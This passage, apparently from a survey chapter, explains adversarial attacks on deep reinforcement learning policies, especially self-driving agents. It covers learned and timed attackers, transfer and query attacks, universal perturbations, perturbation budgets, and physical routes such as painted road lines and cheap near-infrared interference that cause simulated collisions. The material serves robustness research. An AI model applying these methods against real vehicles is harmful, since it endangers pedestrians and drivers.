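An attacker can also learn from the victim's responses. In the SA-MDP, finding the strongest attacker against a fixed policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used this result to build a practical attack. A second neural network receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the program trims to the budget and adds to the observation. They trained this network with PPO to make the victim's reward as low as possible. The attacker needs no gradients from the victim and only has to run it many times. Because it learns from whole episodes, it can discover that leaving the car alone on the empty road leads to a greater loss of reward later. However, training by trial and error may not find the strongest attacker.

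The learned attacker's weakness is that it learns by trial and error, which becomes very slow when it must choose many numbers. It chooses fifteen numbers per step for the braking agent's list, but 28,224 for an agent that plays Atari games from screen images. In the Atari tests by Sun and colleagues, the learned attacker barely affected most victims, and the Pong agent still scored 20 out of 21.

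PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director) divides the work between two parts. The *director* learns by reinforcement learning which way to shift the victim's action probabilities. The *actor*, which does not learn, uses the victim's gradients to find the permitted observation that shifts those probabilities furthest in that direction. For an Atari game with 18 actions, the director outputs 18 numbers instead of an image. If the victim always takes its highest-scoring action, as a DQN does, the director only has to choose a target action. For the braking agent, it chooses among four actions, whether the policy's input is a list or an image.

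In principle, this simplification does not weaken the attacker. If the values of the later states under attack are known, the expected result in any state is an average of fixed numbers, one per action, weighted by the victim's action probabilities. If shifting the probabilities in some direction lowers this average, shifting them further in the same direction lowers it more. The attacker therefore only needs to consider the largest possible shift in each direction, which is what the actor looks for. Sun and colleagues prove that no attacker is stronger than the best director combined with such an actor. The proof assumes that the actor always finds the largest shift, but a gradient search through a deep network may miss it.

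Sun and colleagues compared the attacks on four simulated robots, giving each attack the same budgets. The table gives the victim's average reward over 50 episodes, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Robot (number of inputs) | No attack | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (11) | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
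| Walker (17) | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah (17) | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant (111) | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Attacks that take later rewards into account did best throughout. PA-AD had its largest lead over the learned attacker on the robot with the most inputs, as its design would suggest, but it did worse than the learned attacker on HalfCheetah. The two methods' results differ clearly on most of the robots, so at least one method failed to find the strongest attacker there; if both had found it, their results would agree apart from chance. Each result is best read as an upper limit on what the victim would earn against the strongest attacker.

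Individual agents also vary a lot in how much reward they lose. The walker in this comparison lost 36% of its reward under maximal action difference, while the walker that Zhang and colleagues attacked with the same budget in 2020 lost 3%.

### Choosing when to interfere

An attacker may want to falsify as few observations as possible, to save effort or to escape notice. At ten time steps per second, an approach of 1.5 seconds has fifteen steps, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible sets of steps to attack. For a minute of driving, the number of sets has 181 digits, so attackers use simple rules to choose which steps to attack.

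*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) describes one such rule for Pong, in which the attacker interferes only when the agent's estimate of its future reward is high, because the agent is about to score. This was more efficient than perturbing every frame, but the rule suits games in which the moments of high expected reward are also the critical ones. In the driving example, the best available value is 0 on the empty road and −4 at the crosswalk, so the attacker would interfere on the empty road rather than at the crosswalk.

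The difference between the highest and lowest Q-values, max Q − min Q, is a better measure of importance. It is 0.6 on the empty road and 56 at the crosswalk. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) uses a version of this measure in its *strategically timed attack*. The attacker converts the Q-values to probabilities with the softmax function and subtracts the lowest probability from the highest. When the result exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker pushes the agent towards its least preferred action. In five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the time steps did as much damage on average as attacking all of them.

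For the invented values, the difference in probability is 0.15 on the empty road and 0.99 at the crosswalk, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. However, the conversion depends on the scale of the rewards. If the penalty for braking on the empty road were ten times as large, max Q − min Q would rise to 6, still about a ninth of the value at the crosswalk, but the difference in probability would rise to 0.86, almost as high as at the crosswalk. Dividing all Q-values by a constant, called the temperature, before the conversion reduces this problem. With a temperature of 10, the empty road would score 0.15 and the crosswalk 0.59. Lin and colleagues used a temperature of 1.

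Both measures also miss attacks that need several steps, because Q-values are calculated as if the agent will act correctly from the next step on. If a cautious agent starts to brake with several metres to spare, missing one step barely reduces the reward, and the difference stays small until the car has stopped. An attacker who waits for a large difference therefore never interferes, even though several false observations in a row would have made the collision unavoidable. Such an attacker is more likely to succeed against an agent that brakes only at the last safe moment. Qiaoben and colleagues prove more generally that timed attacks of this kind can miss the worst outcome, because the rule for choosing when to attack ignores where the worst state lies.

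### Steering towards a chosen state

Sometimes the attacker wants a specific outcome, not just a low return, such as a collision with a particular obstacle. The *enchanting attack* of Lin and colleagues tries to bring the agent to a chosen state within a set number of steps. A separate network, trained on video of the game, predicts the image that would follow a sequence of actions. The attacker samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final images are closest to the target, and samples new sequences that resemble them. After several rounds, the attacker falsifies the current observation so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence. The attacker then plans again from the new state, in case the agent did something else.

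In three of the five games, the attack led agents to targets less than 40 steps away in more than 70% of trials. It was less successful in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video predictions were less accurate. An attacker would have the same difficulty predicting whether a pedestrian will step into the road.

The choice of target states also makes the result hard to apply to safety. Lin and colleagues generated the targets by letting the game run with random actions, which avoided choosing them by hand and guaranteed that each was reachable. But success on these targets doesn't show how often an attacker could bring about a rare and dangerous state that a good policy avoids.

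### Attacking without the victim's network

Most of these attacks use the victim's weights, which a car maker would normally keep secret. One way around this is *transfer*. The attacker trains a substitute policy for the same task, computes false observations against it, and uses them on the real victim.

Huang and colleagues tested transfer at two levels of knowledge. In the first, the attacker knew the training algorithm and the network's structure but not the victim's random starting weights. In the second, the attacker didn't know the algorithm either. The attacks did less damage as the attacker knew less, but the damage remained substantial in most games. Changing a few pixels by large amounts worked almost as well between algorithms as with full access, possibly because such changes can draw meaningful objects. In one Pong example, the computed perturbation was a fake ball below the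 real one, and any competent Pong agent has to track the ball.

*Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017) reports that more than 70% of the perturbations computed for one DQN also affected a second one. The two networks had similar structures and had learned from the same recorded experience, which made transfer easier. The attacker in the tests by Huang and colleagues also had access to the victim's training environment. An attacker targeting a commercial car would have to build a substitute for that environment as well.

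An attacker can instead *query* the victim by feeding it altered observations and recording what it does. Suppose a lane-changing agent receives the distances and speeds of six surrounding cars, twelve numbers in all. An attacker who can see the agent's Q-values can change one number at a time and estimate the full gradient from thirteen queries. If only the chosen lane is visible, most small changes have no visible effect, so the attacker must first find an observation where the choice is about to flip. For an agent that reads 28,224 pixel values, changing one value at a time takes 28,225 queries to estimate a single gradient.

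An attacker could not query a moving car fast enough. At ten decisions per second, the sixteen queries needed for the braking agent's fifteen inputs take 1.6 seconds, slightly longer than the whole approach to the crosswalk. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, similarly reject such attacks as unrealistic because the attacker would have to try many versions of the same moment and reset the environment in between. However, an attacker who owns a copy of the system can do this in advance. The learned attacker of Zhang and colleagues treats the victim as a black box and still did more damage than attacks with full access to the network, so practising on the system can help an attacker more than knowing the network's weights.

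### Computing the perturbation in advance

Tekgul and Marchal compute in advance a single *universal perturbation* that an attacker can add to any observation. The attacker, who in this case has the victim's weights, records one episode and keeps the observations in which the agent strongly prefers some actions over others. A program goes through these observations one by one. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change the agent's choice, the program adds the smallest further change that would succeed and trims the total to fit the budget. It repeats this until the perturbation works on a large enough share of the recorded observations.

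In three Atari games, changes of at most 1% of the pixel range reduced the return by up to 100%. Applying the stored perturbation took about 0.027 milliseconds per observation, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for earlier fast attacks.

The main advantage of using the same perturbation for every image may be that the attacker no longer has to see the current observation before altering it. Speed may matter less, since even the earlier fast attacks would be quick enough. At 60 images per second, an attacker has almost 17 milliseconds for each image, and the braking agent decides only every 100 milliseconds. Using the same perturbation also means the attacker doesn't have to rewrite images in the agent's memory. By the time a new image arrives, the agent has already stored the previous ones, and an attack designed for the whole set would have to change them. If every image received the same perturbation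 on arrival, the stored ones already contain it.

One perturbation for all situations gives the attacker little control over what the agent does instead. CopyCAT, a method described in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), prepares one perturbation per action. The braking agent has four actions, so the attacker would prepare four perturbations and could apply the one for "no braking" only near the crosswalk. According to the survey, precomputed perturbations are less effective than those made for each observation, but Tekgul and Marchal found theirs comparable to earlier attacks in the games they tested.

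For a policy whose input is a list of object positions, a universal perturbation is a constant offset, such as shifting every pedestrian's reported position two metres to one side. This could make someone who has just left the kerb appear to be on the pavement, but a pedestrian in the middle of a seven-metre road would still appear to be on the road.

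## What a limit on perturbation size does and does not capture

If the attacker may report anything, the observations carry no usable information, as in the three-state example, and comparing defences is pointless. Researchers therefore give the attacker a perturbation budget, ε. In most studies, the attacker may report any observation within a distance ε of the true one under a chosen norm. The value of ε means little without the norm and the scale of the inputs. A budget of 0.05 could allow a change of 13 grey levels in an image or 10 metres in a list of distances.

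### What a small budget may stand for

A limit on perturbation size can be read as a way to keep people from noticing the change. According to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, earlier attacks stayed within a norm limit to avoid detection. This makes sense if a remote operator watches the camera feed, or if an investigator replays the recorded images after a crash. But passengers look through the windscreen, and often nobody sees what the network receives. If the input is a list of fifteen numbers, there is no image in which a person could notice a change.

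In 2020, Zhang and colleagues considered sensor error, using the example of a car that locates itself by GPS and plans a route so close to a wall that a small error in its position leads to a crash. No attacker is needed, because ε describes how inaccurate a working sensor can be. This interpretation holds if ε is set from each sensor's accuracy, in that sensor's own units. It does not cover faults such as detection software missing a pedestrian, which leaves her out of the list of detected objects rather than slightly changing her position.

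A perturbation budget may also represent an attacker's limited access, but a norm usually describes access poorly. Huang and colleagues often halved game scores with pixel changes of a thousandth of the range from black to white. That is about a quarter of one grey level, which is too small for an 8-bit image to store. Unless the software averages several camera pixels into each input, the attacker has to alter the network's input after the image has been converted to decimal numbers, and someone who can do that can probably replace the whole image.

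Listing the inputs an attacker can reach is a more natural way to describe access. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019) does this for agents that defend an emulated network of 100 computers. The observation has one bit for each computer (compromised or not) and one for each of the 172 links (up or down). Flipping a bit always changes it by 1, so a small ε would rule out every attack. Han and colleagues instead let the attacker misreport only a few chosen computers, with at most two false alarms and two missed intrusions per step. The equivalent for a car would be an attacker who controls the radar but not the camera.

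### An image budget in pixels

Take one greyscale frame of 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A maximum-norm budget of 15/255 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 15 grey levels. If the attacker uses the full allowance everywhere, the Euclidean size of the perturbation is

√(7,056 × (15/255)²) = 84 × 0.0588 ≈ 4.9.

If the limit is instead a Euclidean norm of 4.94, the attacker can still make the same faint change to every pixel, but can also concentrate the change on a few of them. Turning one pixel from black to white adds 1 to the sum of squares, which can be at most 4.94², or about 24.4, so the attacker can change up to 24 pixels this way.

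A perturbation within this limit can erase a pedestrian who appears small in the image. With a camera that covers 50 degrees from top to bottom, a person 1.7 metres tall and 19 metres away is about eight pixels high and two or three wide. If she differs from the road by only half the range from black to white, repainting each pixel counts only a quarter as much toward the limit as changing it from black to white, so the attacker can repaint 97 pixels.

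Under the maximum norm, the attacker cannot do this. If the pedestrian is 100 grey levels darker than the road, the attacker can lighten her by 15 levels and darken the road by 15, which still leaves a difference of 70. She could vanish only if she already barely stood out, for instance in dark clothes at night.

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* shows what this budget looks like on images from a driving simulator. After an attack with a maximum norm of 15/255, the noise is easy to see but too small to change what the image shows, so the pedestrians are still on the crosswalk. Such an attack works only because the network responds wrongly to noise that would not mislead a person. A limit on perturbation size is different from a limit on how realistic an image looks or how statistically unusual it is.

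### A budget in metres and seconds

The conversion is different for a policy that reads distances and speeds. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that turn left across traffic in a simulator, with budgets of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07 under the maximum norm. The observation is 26 numbers: the car's own speed and heading, plus the distance, bearing, speed and heading of each of six vehicles within 200 metres.

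The figures below are illustrative. They assume that the software divides distances by 200 metres and speeds by the simulator's maximum of 15 metres per second.

| Budget ε | Error in distance | The same error as headway at 15 m/s | Error in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 6 m | 0.40 s | 0.45 m/s |
| 0.05 | 10 m | 0.67 s | 0.75 m/s |
| 0.07 | 14 m | 0.93 s | 1.05 m/s |

Under these assumptions, the budgets are large. A car travelling at 15 metres per second needs about 15 metres to stop under the hardest braking the simulator allows, 7.6 metres per second squared. An error of 10 metres is two thirds of that distance, and a sensor that misplaced a nearby car by that much would be faulty. If the software divided distances by 50 metres instead, a budget of 0.05 would allow an error of 2.5 metres, which a car at the same speed covers in 0.17 seconds.

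These results are hard to interpret without knowing what distance the budget represents. An agent that Wei and colleagues trained with PPO had no collisions without an attack, but collided in 82% of episodes at a budget of 0.03 and 90% at 0.07. The agent is alarmingly fragile if 0.03 means half a metre, but if it means 6 metres, a careful human driver given the same false distances might crash too. Results for one budget may also be a poor guide to results for a slightly larger one. The agent that Wei and colleagues trained to resist such attacks collided in 4.4% of episodes at 0.05 and 38.7% at 0.07.

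A single ε for all inputs also treats a 10-metre error in distance here as equal to an error of 0.75 metres per second in speed, though the two have little to do with each other. A separate limit for each sensor would be easier to justify.

A small change to a list of object positions can alter its meaning. For example, a shift of half a metre can put a pedestrian who has just left the kerb back on the pavement. A perturbation limit of 15/255 on an image does not allow a comparable change to a clearly visible pedestrian.

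### Random noise and worst-case noise of the same size

A budget limits the size of a perturbation but not how the attacker chooses it. In the robot tests by Sun and colleagues, random noise did far less damage than the strongest attacks with the same budget.

Two studies seem to disagree about how harmful random noise is. Pattanaik and colleagues found that even a "naive" attack with random noise degraded their agents. Han and colleagues write that this is contrary to their findings. In their preliminary experiments, for which they did not publish figures, flipping bits at random did less damage than choosing the flips that made the agent's best action least likely. They point to differences between the studies in observation size and available actions.

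The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. The naive attack is the random sampling described earlier, which differs from plain noise because the attacker keeps the most damaging of several draws. If a single draw has a 5% chance of causing a bad action, fifty draws have a 92% chance of including at least one that does. The attack is therefore a crude search for the worst case, and it needs access to the agent's Q-values.

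A random perturbation is also less likely to be close to the most damaging one when the agent has more inputs. The chance that its direction is within 45 degrees of the worst direction is 25% with two inputs, 9% with four and about 0.1% with fifteen. In the two small control tasks that Pattanaik and colleagues used, a few random draws will therefore often include one close to the worst perturbation. The network-defence agent has 272 inputs, and most flips probably don't affect its next decision.

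Han and colleagues also attacked their agents during training. Occasional random errors in the training data may do little lasting harm, because the agent also sees many correct observations. Neither study shows that an agent can safely ignore sensor noise, or that such noise is as dangerous as an attack.

### Rotations and one-pixel shifts

Korkmaz (2023) argues in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* that work on norm limits has missed simple changes that policies are just as sensitive to. She rotated Atari screen images by a few degrees, or shifted them by a pixel or two, and applied the same change to every frame. These changes require no access to the victim's network.

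The table shows how much score the agent lost, as a fraction of the difference between its normal score and the lowest possible score. The last column is for perturbations computed with the Carlini–Wagner method, which uses the agent's network to find the smallest change that alters its choice.

| Game | Rotation | Loss | Shift (across, down) | Loss | Loss from computed perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
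| Bank Heist | 1.4° | 99.7% | 1, 1 pixels | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| James Bond | 1.6° | 63.5% | 0, 1 | 86.5% | 45.1% |
| Pong | 3° | 99.0% | 2, 1 | 100% | 99.5% |
| River Raid | 1.8° | 94.2% | 1, 2 | 93.5% | 92.8% |
| Time Pilot | 5° | 58.1% | 2, 2 | 62.3% | 56.7% |

The differences for James Bond and Time Pilot are uncertain, with standard errors of 14 to 23 percentage points. The computed perturbations are also a fairly weak attack, because the method looks for any change in the agent's action, even a harmless one. It is still striking that a shift of one or two pixels does about as much damage as these perturbations.

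A norm limit excludes such shifts because their norms are large. Suppose a white area meets a black one along a vertical edge that runs the full height of the frame. Moving the edge by one pixel turns 84 pixels from black to white. The maximum norm of this change is 1, seventeen times the budget of 15/255, and its Euclidean norm is 9.2, almost twice the 4.9 from the earlier example.

However, the change may look small to people. Korkmaz compared images with LPIPS, a measure that uses the activations of an image-recognition network to approximate human judgements of similarity. In River Raid, the rotated images were 0.04 from the originals, and those with computed perturbations were 0.27 from them. The rotated images were closer in all five games, though only slightly in Bank Heist (0.052 compared with 0.066). *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* disputes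 that such changes are stealthy. It reports that people can notice them or that a defence that reconstructs clean images can remove them. In its example, a driving image rotated by 3 degrees still shows the pedestrians.

Korkmaz also tested agents trained to resist perturbations within a norm limit. Some were trained with a method of Zhang and colleagues, and others with RADIAL, which Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*. In Bank Heist and Pong, rotation and shifting reduced these agents' scores by at least 99%, much the same as for agents with ordinary training. Blurring in Bank Heist reduced the score of the agent trained with the method of Zhang and colleagues by only 0.3%, while the RADIAL agent and the ordinary agent both lost about 98%.

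Her stronger claim, that ordinary agents are more robust than specially trained ones, rests mainly on tests in which she varied the strength of each change. For example, brightening the image by 3.1 to 20 units made a specially trained agent collapse but hardly affected an ordinary one. But a norm limit can describe a uniform change in brightness. If these units are grey levels, brightening by 3.1 is a perturbation with a maximum norm of 3.1/255. The collapse shows that the agent was not robust at that limit, and training with a larger limit might have helped. Rotations and shifts are better evidence against norm limits themselves.

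Korkmaz's explanation is that computed perturbations mostly add fine-grained variation to the image, whereas changes in brightness and perspective affect broad areas. Training an agent against computed perturbations may therefore not make it any more robust to these broader changes.

Norm limits are still useful because they let a program calculate the highest and lowest outputs that a network can produce across all permitted inputs. The certificates discussed later rely on this calculation. Norm limits also give researchers a common scale. Oikarinen and colleagues could report that their agents withstood perturbations up to five times as large as earlier agents did because the earlier studies had used the same kind of limit. They add that their method could be extended to rotations and changes in colour or brightness.

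Rotations may be easier to test. A fixed rotation is described by a single number, so a tester can try every tenth of a degree from −5 to 5 in 101 runs, whereas nobody can try every perturbation of 28,224 inputs. Designers can also include tilted images in training. The Atari agents were not trained on tilted screens, while a car's camera tilts on every bump, so a driving policy trained on realistic images may well cope better, though the Atari results don't show whether it would.

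### Limits across time

The usual limit on perturbation size applies separately at each step, so an attacker may perturb the observation by the full amount every time, and may raise an input at one step and lower it at the next. Other limits apply to a whole episode.

The simplest rule caps the number of attacked steps. Wei and colleagues allowed at most five in an episode of up to 30. At each step, their trained attacker is given the number of attacks it has left and chooses whether to use one. It is rewarded only for causing a safety-critical failure such as a collision, so it gains nothing from attacks that merely slow the car down. These few attacks produced the collision rates of 82% to 90% above. Another rule could cap the summed size of all perturbations in an episode, which would let the attacker trade one large change for many small ones.

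How much false data a cap on attacked steps allows depends on how long a step lasts. At ten decisions per second, a cap of five steps allows half a second of false data, one observation fewer than the six that made a collision unavoidable in the crosswalk example. At one decision per second, the same cap allows five seconds. A single false report could also count as one attacked step or as five, because the braking agent's input covers five time steps and the report remains in it for five decisions.

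Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, limit how fast the perturbation can change. Their example is wind, which rarely blows hard from one side and then hard from the other a moment later. If pₜ is the perturbation at step t, the attacker must satisfy both

‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄.

Two perturbations within ε of zero differ by at most 2ε, so the second condition has no effect if ε̄ is 2ε or more. Liang and colleagues mostly set ε̄ to ε/5, so a full swing from +ε to −ε takes at least ten steps.

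The extra condition can only take options away from the attacker, so it cannot make the strongest possible attack stronger, but it sometimes made the attacks used in practice stronger. Against one robustly trained agent, the attacker did well with ε̄ at 0.02 and less well as the condition was relaxed. Liang and colleagues suggest that the smaller range makes good attacks easier to find, and that a walking robot has more trouble withstanding a steady push in one direction than alternating pushes. Han and colleagues saw something similar in one of their training-time attacks, where one false alarm and one missed intrusion per step did more damage than two of each. A tested attack may therefore be far weaker than the strongest one its budget permits.

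An agent that does well against the usual attacks may therefore still fail against steadier ones. Some of the robustly trained robots kept their balance under attacks that could change freely but fell to one side under coupled ones. GRAD, proposed by Liang and colleagues, trains the agent against a growing collection of attackers. Under coupled attacks on observations, its agents earned on average 45% more reward than the strongest alternative. GRAD had an advantage over most of the other methods because it trained against coupled attacks, though one of the others had also done so.

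At the crosswalk, suppose the attacker may shift the pedestrian's reported position by up to 2 metres, and may increase the shift by at most 0.4 metres every tenth of a second. Reaching the full shift from zero takes half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres, so the attacker has to begin earlier. The pedestrian now appears to move to the pavement instead of jumping there. But a shift growing this fast adds 4 metres per second to her apparent speed, which is a running pace, and software that checks for plausible walking speeds could still detect the attack.

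## Delivering a false observation in the physical world

In a simulator, an attacker can move a pedestrian's reported position by two metres with one line of code, because the attacker's program can change the agent's input directly. To do the same to a car on the road, the attacker first needs a way to change what the car observes. The three ways are altering data inside the vehicle, interfering with a sensor from outside, and placing something in the scene. These methods require very different kinds of access and give the attacker very different amounts of control.

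### Three routes to the observation

Most attacks described so far assume that the attacker has access to the data inside the vehicle. The attacker can read the car's sensor data at every step, change any input, and compute a new perturbation for each decision if the computation is fast enough. Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, consider such attacks impractical because they require so much access.

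An attacker with that much access may also have little reason to falsify observations, since someone who can rewrite the camera image may be able to cancel the brake command directly. Falsifying the observation makes more sense for an attacker who can reach the sensor data but not the controls, or who wants the car's records to look as if the policy had made a mistake.

An attacker can interfere with a sensor from outside by sending it light, heat or radio signals. The attacker must be within range but needs no access to the software. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, 2025) reports an attack that costs less than 50 US dollars and takes a few tens of seconds to deploy. People cannot see near-infrared light, but some cameras on autonomous vehicles record it. An attacker beside the road can watch the traffic and choose when to act, but cannot see the car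 camera's image or set its individual pixels.

Placing something in the scene, such as paint, a sign or a patterned object, requires the least access, since anyone can reach a roadside. It also gives the least control, because the attacker usually has to choose the object before the car arrives, without knowing whether a pedestrian will be there.

| What simulated attacks assume | Altering data inside the vehicle | Interfering with a sensor from outside | Placing something in the scene |
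|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker knows the true state at every step | Nearly: the attacker sees the car's own sensor data | Partly: the attacker can watch the road | No, if the object is in place before the car arrives |
| The attacker controls every pixel | Yes | No: the effect on the image is coarse | No: usually only the pixels that show the object |
| The attacker can change the perturbation at every step | Yes, if the computation keeps up | Partly: the attacker can vary the signal or switch it off | No, unless the object is a screen |

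An attacker can learn about the policy without access to the car by querying a copy of the system in advance. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that does this with fewer queries. For an 84 × 84 image, it takes roughly 1,000 to 6,000 queries to estimate each gradient instead of 14,112, because it concentrates on the parts of the image where the gradient is large. The more thorough versions do almost as much damage as an attack using the full estimate.

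A fixed perturbation may work almost as well as one that changes at every step, as the results with universal perturbations for Atari games suggested. Pan and colleagues found the same with a DQN agent in TORCS, a driving simulator, with perturbations limited to 0.05 under the maximum norm. A new perturbation for every frame reduced the agent's reward over 500 frames from 571 to 5.8. A single perturbation, computed from the first ten frames and added to all the later ones, reduced it to 8.6. But that perturbation covered the whole image and stayed in exactly the same place on the pixel grid, whereas a painted road or a roadside sign covers only part of the image and changes position within it.

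### What a fixed object has to overcome

Because a fixed object has to work for the whole approach, the attacker looks for the pattern δ that maximises

Σₜ h(Iₜ(δ)),

where Iₜ(δ) is the camera image at step t with the pattern in the scene, and h measures the effect on the action, for example the change in steering angle. A pattern that works perfectly in one image and fails in the next nine scores badly on this sum.

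The images also depend on what the car does. In *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020) point out that when a car starts to swerve, its camera images show it out of place in its lane, and it steers back. They placed patterns of coloured rectangles on the road to attack a driving model trained to imitate people, in 40 simulated scenarios. With patterns of five rectangles computed from the images of a single drive, the car's average penalty for traffic violations was 4.17. When the researchers also used images from drives that strayed slightly to the left or right, the penalty rose to 6.65. On this scale, a lane violation adds 2 points, hitting another vehicle 6 and hitting a pedestrian 9.

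Distance limits how much of the image an object can occupy. The camera in the earlier example has 84 pixels covering 50 degrees from top to bottom. In its image, a square sign one metre across is about two pixels high at 40 metres and about nine at 10 metres. Any fine detail in the pattern disappears at a distance, so the network receives something close to a patch of uniform grey. A camera with a higher resolution would record more detail, but the sign would still fill the same small share of the image.

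Paint on the road is even harder to resolve from a distance, because the camera sees it at a shallow angle. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the ground, a stretch of paint two metres long is less than one pixel high at 20 metres and about eight pixels high at 5 metres. The paint therefore has its main effect when the car is very close to it.

In the earlier crosswalk calculation, a collision became unavoidable if the car went six steps without braking, starting 21 metres from the pedestrian. The car covers about 8 metres in those steps, so the pattern has to work only over that distance. A one-metre sign beside the pedestrian would occupy about 18 of the image's 7,056 pixels at the start of that stretch and about 50 at the end. If a cautious policy starts to brake further away, the pattern also has to work from further away, where it occupies even fewer pixels.

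Changing light is another obstacle. Yang and colleagues computed their patterns for a clear day at noon and tested them in other conditions. With five rectangles, the average penalty fell from 6.65 to 5.87 under cloud, 5.26 in rain and 4.37 at sunset, the last a drop of about a third. Most of the patterns still caused violations in these conditions.

These are simulated roads, where paint has exactly the colour that the program specifies. Pan and colleagues list the problems with a real object. A printer can't reproduce every colour in a computed pattern, the camera shifts the colours again and adds noise, and whoever mounts the pattern will get its position and angle slightly wrong. They propose computing the pattern against many randomly altered versions of the scene, with different brightness, contrast, rotation and placement. The result should work tolerably across all of them, though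 probably less well in any one version than a pattern computed for that version alone.

### Tests on driving and robot policies

In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) painted virtual black lines on the roads of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They wanted changes that anyone could make and that human drivers would ignore, as they do tyre marks. Their program tried a single line or two parallel lines at many positions and angles. For each pattern, it ran a short drive along a straight road or around a bend and recorded whether the car entered the opposite lane, left the road or hit something.

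The researchers tested both of the trained drivers that came with the simulator. Each takes camera images and controls the steering, accelerator and brake. One had learned by reinforcement learning, with the A3C algorithm, and the other by imitating human drivers. Some lines caused both drivers to commit violations. An extended study, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, Garimella and colleagues, 2019), reports that the attacks succeeded more often against the driver trained by reinforcement learning.

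This result may reflect the A3C driver's poor driving rather than reinforcement learning itself, because that driver was already the weaker of the two on unfamiliar roads without any attack. Boloor and colleagues therefore concentrated on the imitation-trained driver, and the detailed figures below are all for it.

The extended study used Bayesian optimisation, a search method that chooses each new trial based on the results of earlier ones. After 400 random patterns, it tried 600 more in each scenario. When the search aimed for the largest absolute change in steering, the car collided in 95.2% of these 600 runs on a right-hand bend and 7.5% on a straight road. On a left-hand bend it never collided, but it entered the opposite lane in 99.8% of runs. The search keeps returning to patterns similar to those that have already worked, so a high percentage shows that it found a group of effective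 patterns, not that an arbitrary black line is likely to cause a crash.

When the search's objective was instead the sum of the steering angles, with right as positive and left as negative, collisions on the right-hand bend fell to 9.5%. A car that swerves left and then corrects to the right can have nearly the same total as a car that never swerved, so the sum often fails to distinguish a successful attack from a failed one. A tester who used only this objective would have concluded that the driver was much safer than it was.

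Boloor and colleagues suspect that the painted lines work because the network treats them as a kerb and steers away from them. On a right-hand bend, the network normally steered right, with an output of +0.58. With two lines on the road it steered left, at −0.18, close to its output of −0.24 on an ordinary left-hand bend. The lines influenced the network more than any other part of the image, and the pattern of influence resembled the one that a kerb produces on a left-hand bend.

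It was harder to make the car go in a direction the attacker chose. This attack, called hijacking, succeeds if the car goes the chosen way at an intersection without committing any violation. Success rates ranged from 0% for making the car turn left when it should go straight to 25.9% for making it go straight when it should turn right.

Buddareddygari and colleagues pursued a similar goal against a policy trained by reinforcement learning, an actor-critic agent in CarRacing, a simple simulated racing game viewed from above. The attacker places a patterned rectangle of 25 × 30 pixels beside the track to make the car reach a chosen place within 25 steps. The researchers trained another network to predict the next image from the current image and action. This let them compute a gradient from the car's position at later steps back through its earlier decisions to the pattern. The enchanting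 attack described earlier also predicted future images, but it could falsify every new observation, whereas here the pattern stays the same throughout.

They compared the computed pattern with random patterns of the same size. The table shows the change in the agent's total reward over the 25 steps.

| Section of track | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0% | −17.7% |
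| Left-hand bend | 0% | −32.3% |
| Right-hand bend | −10.7% | −32.2% |

The car got close to the chosen place in all three cases but did not match the intended orientation. On the straight section, for example, it went only partly off the track, although the attack was meant to put it completely off. The attack still worked when the researchers moved the object nearer to the track, but weakened when they moved it partly out of view.

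The pattern was conspicuous, since its pixels could change by up to 90% of the range from black to white. When the limit was 10%, the pattern affected the agent's actions no more than a random pattern did. A tight perturbation budget like those discussed in the previous section would therefore have excluded the attacks that worked. The object's size, position and visibility are probably better indicators of a physical attack's strength than a norm is.

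CarRacing also removes much of what makes a physical attack difficult. Seen from above, an object hardly changes size as the car approaches, and there is no weather, printer or lens. The attacker knew the whole policy network. The result shows that one unchanging pattern can steer a learned policy over a series of decisions, which was not obvious beforehand. However, it gives little idea of how well such a pattern would work beside a real road.

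Pan and colleagues tested their attack on a physical robot, and describe it as the first on a deep reinforcement learning system in one. They used an Anki Vector, a small toy robot with a camera, in a closed playground. Its DQN policy chose between going forward, turning left and turning right. In training, it had earned 3 points for moving forward and lost 10 for hitting anything. The researchers printed a computed pattern, mounted it in five positions relative to the robot's view, and turned the robot through 50 viewing angles between −60 and 60 degrees. They counted the attack as successful when the robot chose the attacker's target action, which was the worst one according to the policy.

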